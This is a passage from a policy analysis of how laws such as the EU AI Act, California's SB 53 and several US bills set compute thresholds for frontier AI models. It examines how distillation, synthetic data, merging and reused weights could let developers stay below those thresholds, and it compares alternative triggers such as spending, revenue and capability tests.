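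Pistillo and Villalobos argue that few organisations would be affected, since fewer than 40 had trained models above 10^24 FLOP when they wrote. But that figure supports only the discount rule, because the teacher rule has no such minimum. They acknowledge that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow quickly, and give the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six made using outputs from OpenAI's models.

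Setting a minimum training cost for coverage resolves much of this objection. Training a student model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $42,000 at the same price as before, far below New York's former floor of $5 million. A floor in dollars exempts larger training runs as compute becomes cheaper, because the same sum buys more operations. SB 1047 would have made this problem slightly worse by raising its floor with inflation. A floor in operations would avoid the problem, though regulators would have to lower it as training methods improved.

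Keeping the original developer responsible for small derivatives, as SB 1047 did, also avoids regulating thousands more companies. This works better for closed models than for published weights, because the owner can monitor or withdraw access to a closed model but can't recall weights or monitor their use once they are published.

### One discount for many techniques

A fixed tenfold discount is harder to defend than a floor because the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collect range from about twofold to fiftyfold. Some of their figures also measure how much smaller a student is than its teacher, rather than how much less compute it needed. A student a tenth of the teacher's size takes about as much compute to train as the teacher did if it trains on ten times as many tokens.

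The discount also creates a sharp jump. In the EU, a developer could train a conventional model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold, while a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and even a little help from a weak teacher would be covered. The rule could treat that student as equal to a conventional model above 10^25 FLOP even if the teacher, the labels and the student together took only 6 × 10^24. There is little reason to do so, because distillation saves no compute once the teacher's training is included.

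Supporters can reply that a threshold is only a filter, and that in the EU a provider could contest the result. That is a fair defence of rough figures in general, but the teacher rule achieves more with less guesswork, because it needs no estimate of the savings and applies only where a model above the threshold has contributed. The rule would also need a minimum amount of teacher output, or it would cover cases where a large teacher contributed very little, such as by grading a few answers.

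### Unknown ancestors

Lineage rules depend on facts that a developer may not know, such as how much compute was used to train a downloaded model or where purchased text came from.

The supplier of base weights can usually be identified, so the law can require it to pass on the compute figure, as the earlier SB 1047 draft did. Another option is the European Commission's method, which substitutes a legal threshold for an unknown figure. Mixed datasets are more difficult, but a teacher rule requires less information about them than a full count does. A developer has to know whether any major contributor was above the threshold, not how many operations went into each answer. A regulator could publish a list of models above the threshold. It could also limit the duty to developers that knew, or should have known, where their data came from, as the Commission proposed for modifiers in a test it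 later dropped.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A rule that added a named base model's compute to the compute used to modify it could meet both conditions if suppliers disclosed their totals. A distillation clause would be harder for outsiders to verify, because finished weights don't reliably show what text the model was trained on.

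## The view that other triggers should replace or back up the compute count

Critics of compute thresholds expect developers to keep finding uses of compute that no counting rule anticipated. They propose regulating companies based on what they spend or earn, or models based on what they cost or how they perform in tests. Some would replace the compute count with one of these triggers, and others would use both. Several of these alternatives would still miss a model built largely from outside inputs.

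### Why critics expect the count to fall behind

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early version of this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and noted that no model then in use had reached the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order.

Two months later, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

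Caputo (2025) explains that when progress came from larger pre-training runs, regulators could roughly predict how capable the next model would be and prepare for it. That becomes harder as developers turn to other methods.

More complete records would not fully solve the problem, according to the article that Epoch AI wrote with staff from Google DeepMind. A regulator would also need to know how much each kind of operation improves a model, and nobody has good estimates. The gain from reinforcement learning, for instance, may depend on the base model and the reward model, so an operation does not add a fixed amount. Regulators could keep up by adjusting the threshold if the only change were that pre-training was becoming more efficient.

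Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a counting rule has to answer, including whether a developer should count the extra compute when a run fails and restarts from a saved version, and what to do about models that keep learning after release. Their hardest case is AI systems that do research. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then trains a new model that stays below it. The older model supplied neither weights nor training data, so even a rule based on lineage would probably miss its contribution.

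They concede that lawmakers could answer all these questions, and the European Commission has already answered some. But they object that the answers would be complicated, would need frequent revision and might differ between states, so that one state might cover a model that another exempts.

### Company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, much as financial regulators do. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

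When a rule covers a company rather than individual models, the company's duties can extend to everything it does, including how it guards its research secrets and uses unreleased models. Regulators also no longer have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

A spending trigger works best for a company whose research compute far exceeds its final training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a minority of it on final training runs of released models. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research and releases the student model from the earlier example. At the earlier price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, training the student costs $7.2 million, or about 0.4% of the budget. The trigger still covers the company, whose duties could extend to the unreleased teacher.

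A specialist firm could make the same student for far less than $1 billion. Training the teacher, producing the soft labels and training the student take 6.48 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which costs about $65 million. Even if salaries and failed experiments raised the total tenfold, to about $650 million, the firm would still be exempt.

The trigger is weaker still for a small firm that builds on a large firm's weights. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The start-up spends about $30 million on compute, and its accounts don't include the $200 million the original developer spent. A dollar count includes only what each developer paid, so purchased data counts at its price, however much compute the seller used. At $10 per million tokens, for instance, 3 trillion tokens would add $30 million.

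Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach misses companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many of them. The trigger would still cover a large company that publishes its model's weights, and a regulator could require that company to assess, before release, what others might do with them.

### Affiliates under common ownership

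A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its budget between subsidiaries. Suppose one subsidiary spends $700 million a year on a teacher model and another spends $500 million on student models. Neither exceeds a $1 billion trigger, though together they spend $1.2 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to a single "individual or entity", which a company could try to get around by splitting itself up. They point out that other areas of law already deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious, since so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. That is a good answer for split companies, but it doesn't help with the start-up, which has no hidden connection to the company whose weights it uses.

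California adds affiliates' revenue to a frontier developer's own when deciding whether it is a "large" one, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, but its definition of a frontier developer has no matching clause for compute. Two subsidiaries could therefore split the training between them, as the unrelated companies A and B did in the earlier example. On a literal reading, neither would be a frontier developer, however much revenue the group had. California could argue that the subsidiaries acted as one developer, but adding affiliates to the compute test would be more reliable.

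### Revenue and training cost

California's revenue test can't make up for a compute count that is too low, because it applies only to developers that already meet the compute test. It could catch more developers only if it were an alternative to the compute test, and even then it would miss a start-up with a capable model and few customers.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, sets both of its thresholds in dollars. It would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

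Cost at standard cloud prices is close to a compute count in different units, so lawmakers would still have to decide whether to include the cost of a base model or teacher. The student in the worked example would be exempt either way, at $7.2 million alone or $65 million with its teacher and labels. The revenue test also delays coverage, because a new system has no sales from the previous year.

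Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would go further by requiring every AI company to have a federal charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new authority. The start-up would probably need a charter without anyone having to count its compute. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company". A broad definition could take in thousands of businesses that only fine-tune existing models.

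### Tested capability

Capability tests measure what a finished model can do, so they can catch a distilled or merged model without any record of how the developer made it. Several versions of SB 1047 included such a trigger. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, they would have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold.

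Ball and Ramakrishnan see several problems with using dangerous capabilities as a trigger. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a model is hardest to assess while still in training. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring new duties. The public currently depends on those developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

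A comparison of general performance would avoid some of these difficulties. Developers already publish benchmark scores to attract customers, so a company that stopped publishing them to escape regulation would find it harder to do so. But such a trigger would do little about models that a company keeps private.

Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act backs up the compute threshold with a capability test. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

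Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. The Commission also considers how widely people use the model. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

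The Commission could designate the student trained on 3 trillion tokens of public synthetic text, even though the student's total under the Commission's guidelines is only 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student performed as well as models above the threshold, the Commission wouldn't have to find out who generated the text or how much compute that took. But it would have to notice the model and build a case for designating it, probably after release.

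Designation is less useful when nobody is clearly responsible for a model. Systemic-risk duties fall on providers, so designating company B's modified model from the earlier example would achieve little unless the Commission also treated B as its provider.

### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending tests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

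| Developer | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

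The money tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Spending on purchased training data would probably count, since the bill includes any amount attributable to developing or training AI.

But a company has to meet the compute test first. It could spend $20 billion in three years and have no duties under the bill if none of its models exceeded 10^26 operations. The same limit applies to the government's emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so that power would not cover a student model below the threshold, however dangerous it was.

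The bill closely follows California's wording on later training, and its definitions don't mention distillation or synthetic data. It is less clear than California's law about whether a start-up that builds on another company's weights must have used enough compute itself to be covered. The bill refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which leaves more room to count the base model's compute.

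The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers only companies that control one another, or are under common control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement.

The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials would have to consider better algorithms when setting the compute threshold, yet these are usually a reason to lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations by using outside inputs, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

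The sponsors had already changed the coverage tests once. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million, according to Roll Call (2026). The July bill removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier, so it would cover a start-up with no sales that trained a model above 10^26 operations. A well-funded laboratory with no products would still avoid the higher tiers, because those require both revenue and spending. Trahan published a summary of a revised bill in November but had not published the text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

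*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

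How far these proposals reach models built from outside inputs will depend on how they define the models they cover. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's subject as "frontier artificial intelligence" and gives no compute, spending or revenue threshold. Government testing would reduce developers' incentive to avoid looking for dangers, but only at companies the law already covered.

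The SAFE AI draft would also let a federal agency require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them. California's governor has recommended a related power, described in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, to cap the compute a company can devote to AI systems that do AI research. Either measure could limit a company that uses one model to design the next, even though the compute used for that research doesn't count toward the new model's training total.

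### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms but think the alternatives are worse. Transformer's late 2024 essay proposes that regulators use compute to select models for testing, then impose restrictions only if the tests find dangerous capabilities. Testing every new model would be expensive, especially for start-ups.

A central argument for the compute count is that a developer knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use. This is a strong argument against relying on revenue, popularity or test results alone, which come later. It is weaker against a spending trigger, because companies also plan their budgets in advance. Transformer replies that the money spent on a model is a poorer guide to its performance than training compute.

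In the two-stage system, testing can clear a harmless model that the compute filter selected, but it can't find a dangerous one that stayed below the threshold by using outside inputs. Transformer therefore suggests adding triggers for training cost and for capability similar to that of models above the threshold, though it calls the second "a bit of a fudge". A regulator could limit spending on safety tests by comparing ordinary benchmark scores first, then testing only the models that match those above the threshold.

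How much this gap matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Transformer focuses on detecting dangerous capabilities when they first appear, which it expects to happen in the largest training runs. If regulators have already tested a teacher model, its student is less likely to surprise them, so missing the student does limited harm. The gap matters much more if the aim is to control the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a small firm's copy could lack the original's safeguards. Transformer sets that problem aside. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that strict controls on possessing powerful models would work without close international coordination, and they favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient to attacks that use AI.

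## How much capability outside inputs supply

The choice between counting rules matters only if outside inputs can replace a large part of a developer's own training. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a measure of this that Matthew Barnett proposed in a 2023 article for Epoch AI. Barnett's "adjusted compute" is the compute a developer would need to train a model from scratch to the same performance. Dividing it by the compute the developer actually used gives the saving. If a student model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have needed 8 × 10^24 without its teacher, the saving is fourfold.

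Published estimates of the savings from outside models and data range from none to more than a hundredfold, partly because researchers calculate them differently. Some count only the compute for new training, while others add the compute used to train the teacher or base model. Many report fewer parameters, fewer tokens or higher test scores instead of measuring compute. The controlled experiments also used far less than 10^25 FLOP, so applying their results to models near a threshold requires a large extrapolation.

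### Assembling a model from separately trained parts

In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) built a language model of 1.3 billion parameters from two halves trained separately. They first trained a small four-layer helper model and cut it in two. They then trained each six-layer half of the target model with one half of the helper in place of the missing layers. The helper's weights stayed frozen, so both halves of the target learned to work with the same helper. The researchers then discarded the helper's layers, joined the two halves of the target and, in some versions, trained the whole model further.

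They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The totals below include the helper's training.

| Method | Perplexity | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.0 | 2.68 × 10^20 |
| Halves joined, no joint training | 19.3 | 1.58 × 10^20 |
| Halves joined, short joint training | 15.9 | 1.89 × 10^20 |
| Longer training of the halves and of the joined model | 15.0 | 2.85 × 10^20 |

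Matching the ordinary model took 6% more compute. The method saves compute only if at least three projects share one helper. The version that reached 15.9 used less compute, but Sabry and colleagues had no ordinary model trained with the same amount for comparison.

A threshold could still miss most of this compute. In the version that matched ordinary training, the joint training at the end took about 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 22% of the total. If other companies had trained the helper and the two halves, counting only the last run would give less than a quarter of the ordinary model's total, even though the method saved no compute overall.

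However, the parts have to fit together. When both halves trained on the same data without a helper, the joined model's perplexity was 38.9, compared with 20.3 when a helper was used. Splitting the model into four parts instead of two also made it worse. Morrison and colleagues' assembled model worked well, but all its experts had started from the same model. A developer is therefore unlikely to gain much by joining parts that unrelated companies trained without a common plan.

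### Enlarging a trained model

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters that its developers grew from a small seed in four stages on modest hardware (single machines with eight chips each). The number of active parameters rose from 1.78 billion to 5.93 billion. Measuring any compute saved by growing the model would require training a second model of the same design from scratch.

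In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enlarged a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of a trillion tokens. The enlarged model's average accuracy was 10.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same amount of new compute. When they held total compute fixed, including the compute already spent on the smaller model, enlargement did about as well as training from scratch or slightly better. Most of the advantage therefore came from compute that a final-run count would leave out. The accuracy gain can't be converted into a compute saving, because it doesn't show how much longer the model trained from scratch would have needed to catch up.

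Even that advantage may not last in a long run. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs with models of 15 million to a billion parameters. They trained each base model on D1 tokens, then either enlarged it or moved it to new data such as computer code, and trained it on another D2 tokens. This formula fitted the final loss best:

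loss = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × log D1) + E

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other constants are positive. A larger D1 lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also brings the exponent on D2 closer to zero, so each further token helps less.

Liew and Kato enlarged a model from half a billion to a billion parameters and compared it with a billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same number of new tokens. The enlarged model was ahead after a short training run, but with enough tokens the model trained from scratch overtook it. Enlarging the smaller model then no longer saved training, even though the comparison favoured it by ignoring the smaller model's original training. This matters for compute thresholds because a developer near one trains on a great many tokens.

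The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues found that a longer-trained base produced a better enlarged model, as Liew and Kato's formula also predicts for a moderate amount of further training. The studies also differed in method. Liew and Kato mainly placed a copy of the whole stack of layers on top of the original. Wang and colleagues found that this disrupts a well-trained model, because it puts early layers after late ones, and that repeating each layer next to the original works better. A better technique may delay the point at which training from scratch outperforms enlarging an existing model.

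The older savings of 20% to 76% should be interpreted with similar care. The highest figure in Pistillo and Villalobos's collection, 76.4%, is for an image model. The same technique saved 59.9% on a small GPT model and 39.2% on BERT-Base, an early language model, and another technique saved 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. These savings, equivalent to about 1.3-fold to fourfold, were on models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

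### Starting from someone else's weights

Barnett's *The Limited Benefit of Recycling Foundation Models* concludes that reusing old models has limited benefit. Simple arithmetic supports this for frontier developers, because their new training runs are usually much larger than their old ones. If the old model took 10^24 FLOP and the new run takes 10^25, the old model can add at most a tenth to the new run's compute, so the saving is at most 1.1-fold. That assumes none of the old model's training is wasted, and Liew and Kato's results suggest that some of it is.

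The arithmetic is very different for a company that builds on a model much larger than any it could train. In the earlier example, a company adds 10^23 FLOP to a downloaded model that was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The result may be no better than the base model, but training an equivalent from scratch would still take about 200 times as much compute as the company used. No experiment is needed to show this, because the company gets the base model's abilities by downloading it.

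Barnett's argument therefore implies a limit on what a leading developer gains from its own earlier models, but not on what other developers gain from the leader's models. Neither case creates much of a gap if a rule counts the compute used to train the base model. If the rule leaves that compute out, developers can reduce their counted compute most by further training a large open model.

### Distillation with and without the teacher's cost

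*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by researchers at Apple and Oxford, is the largest controlled study of distillation from soft labels. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. They trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities, so the results don't mix distillation with ordinary training.

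If a teacher model already exists and its training compute is not counted, a student trained to imitate it can outperform a model of the same size trained ordinarily with the same compute. The student loses this advantage above some limit on compute, because ordinary training on enough text approaches the best result a model of that size can reach, while imitating the teacher's mistakes holds the student back. This limit is higher for larger students, so they benefit over a wider range of compute. Experiments on very small students may therefore understate how much distillation can help large models.

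A student never beats an ordinary model of its size once the teacher's training counts, so the saving is limited. In the earlier worked example, the student's own training took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total with the labels and the teacher's training was 6.48 × 10^25 FLOP. If the formula still holds at that size, the student can't be better than an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters trained with 6.48 × 10^25 FLOP. Leaving the teacher out of the count can then save at most a factor of nine, and the actual saving is probably much smaller.

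The study also calculates how a developer should divide its compute if it has to train the teacher itself. For students above 10 billion parameters and budgets above 10^25 FLOP, the best split is roughly a third each for training the teacher, generating the soft labels and training the student. Counting only the student's training would capture about a third of the compute, so the total could be at most about three times the counted amount. Those budgets are hundreds of times larger than any run in the experiments, so the exact shares are uncertain.

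Past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it, a problem the researchers call the capacity gap. They also found that a teacher's size and length of training affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training therefore produce equally good students if the two teachers predict text equally well. The EU's count treats them differently because it reflects only the teacher's size.

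Some earlier experiments produced much larger numbers, mostly by making easier comparisons. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. This compares the student with its teacher, but measuring the saving requires a comparison with a model of the same size given ordinary training. Pistillo and Villalobos compare distilled models with undistilled ones for MiniLLM, a set of distilled language models from 2023. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

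In a 2018 experiment on kickstarting, in which expert agents teach a new one, an agent with several teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. That figure excludes the teachers' training, and the agents were learning a set of tasks by reinforcement learning, not general language. Research on reincarnation, which reuses earlier training, found savings of 10- to 15-fold for matching an earlier agent but only two- to fivefold for surpassing it, so outside inputs seem to help most when a developer is catching up.

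### Reasoning learned from a stronger model

DeepSeek tested distillation on reasoning by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 worked examples from R1, its reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on competition mathematics problems from AIME and MATH and science questions from GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
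|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The examples contained around 4 billion tokens, so training the largest student on them took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^24 for R1 itself. But the smaller figure excludes the earlier training of the Qwen model that the student started from. The experiment therefore combines two outside inputs, a base model and a teacher's answers, and only the improvement over the base model is due to distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one case in which distillation raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6%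 to 45.8%.

The compute such training saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained without distillation would need several times more pre-training compute to match the students on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. The scores in the table help explain the difference, since the smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME.

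Epoch AI has only patchy, indirect evidence of how much distillation contributes to general abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed too, so sixfold is an upper limit for distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a model matched the broad abilities of a teacher model a hundred times its size.

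*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that even this overstates the help. It says developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to get a model started. The big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. Training on another model's attempts at that stage does harm, the essay says, and the real obstacles are building varied tasks and reliable graders.

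DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports part of this argument. Epoch AI notes that it started without reasoning examples, yet its AIME score rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. A developer can evidently improve a model's reasoning substantially without a teacher model, but it has to supply the compute itself.

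The claim that teachers help only at the start is weaker. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models describes a form of distillation in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher assesses them. A student trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME, compared with 55.0% for one that copied the teacher's answers. The method used a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning. The student learned from its own attempts, so the essay's objection to other models' attempts doesn't apply.

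A tenfold saving on one stage of training reduces total compute by much less than tenfold. Suppose reinforcement learning would take half of a model's training compute, and a teacher model cuts that stage's compute tenfold. Total compute falls to 55% of what it would have been, a 1.8-fold saving. The saving will grow if reinforcement learning's share of compute keeps rising. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

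### Synthetic text in pre-training

There is less evidence on how much capability synthetic text supplies as a general source of training data. Generating phi-4's synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, but this figure doesn't show how much more training phi-4 would have needed on human writing alone.

The answer could be much more than a quarter, since GPT-4o, which Epoch AI names as the source of the data, was stronger than phi-4 and took a lot of compute to train. It could also be less, if careful selection of human text would have worked nearly as well. Olmo 3's sixfold figure covers a whole set of improvements, so we can't use it to decide between these possibilities.

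### Abilities that students fail to pick up

If a distilled model does well only on the tests its developer had in mind, a saving measured on those tests exaggerates the model's capability. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), describes distillation as a way to preserve chosen skills in smaller models. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

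Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memorandum's claim used to be true but no longer always is, and gives the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example. Strength in one field doesn't show that a model matches its teacher everywhere, or that distillation supplied the ability, since a developer's own reinforcement learning can take a model past its teacher. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks would care more about that field than about a broad average, so compute savings limited to one field can't be dismissed.

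### What Chinese developers gain by following

Chinese companies have much less compute than their American rivals, but their models are only months behind. Several researchers have used this to estimate how much companies gain by following the leaders. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own paper on its V4 model puts the gap at three to six months.

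The think tank IFP gives the most explicit estimate for distillation, as reported by the newsletter ChinaTalk. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, closing half of it is equivalent to having four times as much compute (the square root of 16). That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold", though the two estimates aren't independent, because both draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

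Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times.

ChinaTalk thinks that following the leaders is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. Training tasks and specialised datasets become far cheaper a few months after the leaders first buy them. Chinese developers can also copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work, pick up ideas from published research or gossip, and benefit from stolen secrets or weights. Epoch AI is more sceptical about copied ideas, because ideas travel in both directions and a company that learns of a new technique still needs months to train a model with it.

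ChinaTalk's figures aren't fully consistent. It adds two months to the seven-month gap because American companies keep their best models private for a while. If the true gap is nine months and the difference in compute would explain a gap of 13, distillation and every other way of following save Chinese developers only four months combined. Following could save more only if Chinese developers would otherwise trail by more than their shortage of compute implies.

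Other forecasts are less useful here because they combine the effects of distillation and access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months after new limits on both. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells the American models in question, argues that closing chip loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* predicts that losing access to American models would do little harm to Chinese developers, since they could pay human experts to write examples instead.

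A counting rule for a compute threshold could in principle include the compute behind outside inputs, which are model outputs, stolen weights and datasets written by models. Borrowed research ideas and smuggled chips don't belong in this category, because a borrowed idea is an ordinary gain in efficiency and the developer should already be counting the operations that smuggled chips perform.

Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%. If distillation has been narrowing the gap by six months, the gap should start to widen. But the United States also tightened chip restrictions in autumn 2026, so either change could explain a wider gap.

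### Plausible savings and how to measure them

The table gives the savings that seem plausible for each route when a rule counts only the developer's new training.

| Route | Plausible saving | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of a much larger developer's base model | Up to hundreds of times | Little doubt; vanishes if the base counts |
| Further training of a developer's own older, smaller model | About 1.1-fold if the old run was a tenth of the new one | Less if the base had very long training |
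| Enlarging a trained model | 1.3-fold to fourfold | Small models; may vanish in long runs |
| Assembling trained parts | None in total; about fourfold if only the last run counts | One small model |
| Distillation, general ability | Two- to sixfold | Indirect evidence, mixed with other improvements |
| Distillation, one narrow skill | Up to hundreds of times | Depends on the test |
| Synthetic text in pre-training | Unknown | Only its cost has a published estimate |

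On these figures, a distilled model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, could have the general ability of an ordinary model trained with about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap is real, but the tenfold discount that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed is probably too large for general ability.

An experiment would narrow the range. Researchers could train ordinary models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and plot their scores against compute. They could then train models of the same sizes with one outside input at a time, and use the plot to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each score. At the earlier price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, each set of three runs would cost about $1.1 million. Four sets, one ordinary and one each for soft labels, synthetic text and enlargement, would cost about $4.4 million, plus the cost of any teachers.

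The tests would have to be new, so that nobody could have prepared a model for them, and would have to cover factual knowledge as well as mathematics. The researchers would also need several teachers of different strengths, because the capacity gap means that a single teacher could make distillation look better or worse than it is. They should also give every model the same reinforcement learning before the final test, because the advantage of learning from a teacher may shrink once the other models have learned from their own attempts.

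## Whether developers have reason to stay below a threshold, and what they have done

If outside inputs reduce the training compute developers need by a factor of two to six, some developers could stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. They have reason to do so only if using outside inputs is less burdensome than crossing the threshold. The burden of crossing depends on whether the rule requires reports, requires permission or forbids the training.

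### What a reporting duty costs

The EU and state thresholds trigger duties, so crossing one costs a developer only what it spends to meet them. Public figures for this spending are scarce, so the table compares three assumed amounts with the cost of a training run, at the earlier price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. The middle amount would pay ten specialists $300,000 each.

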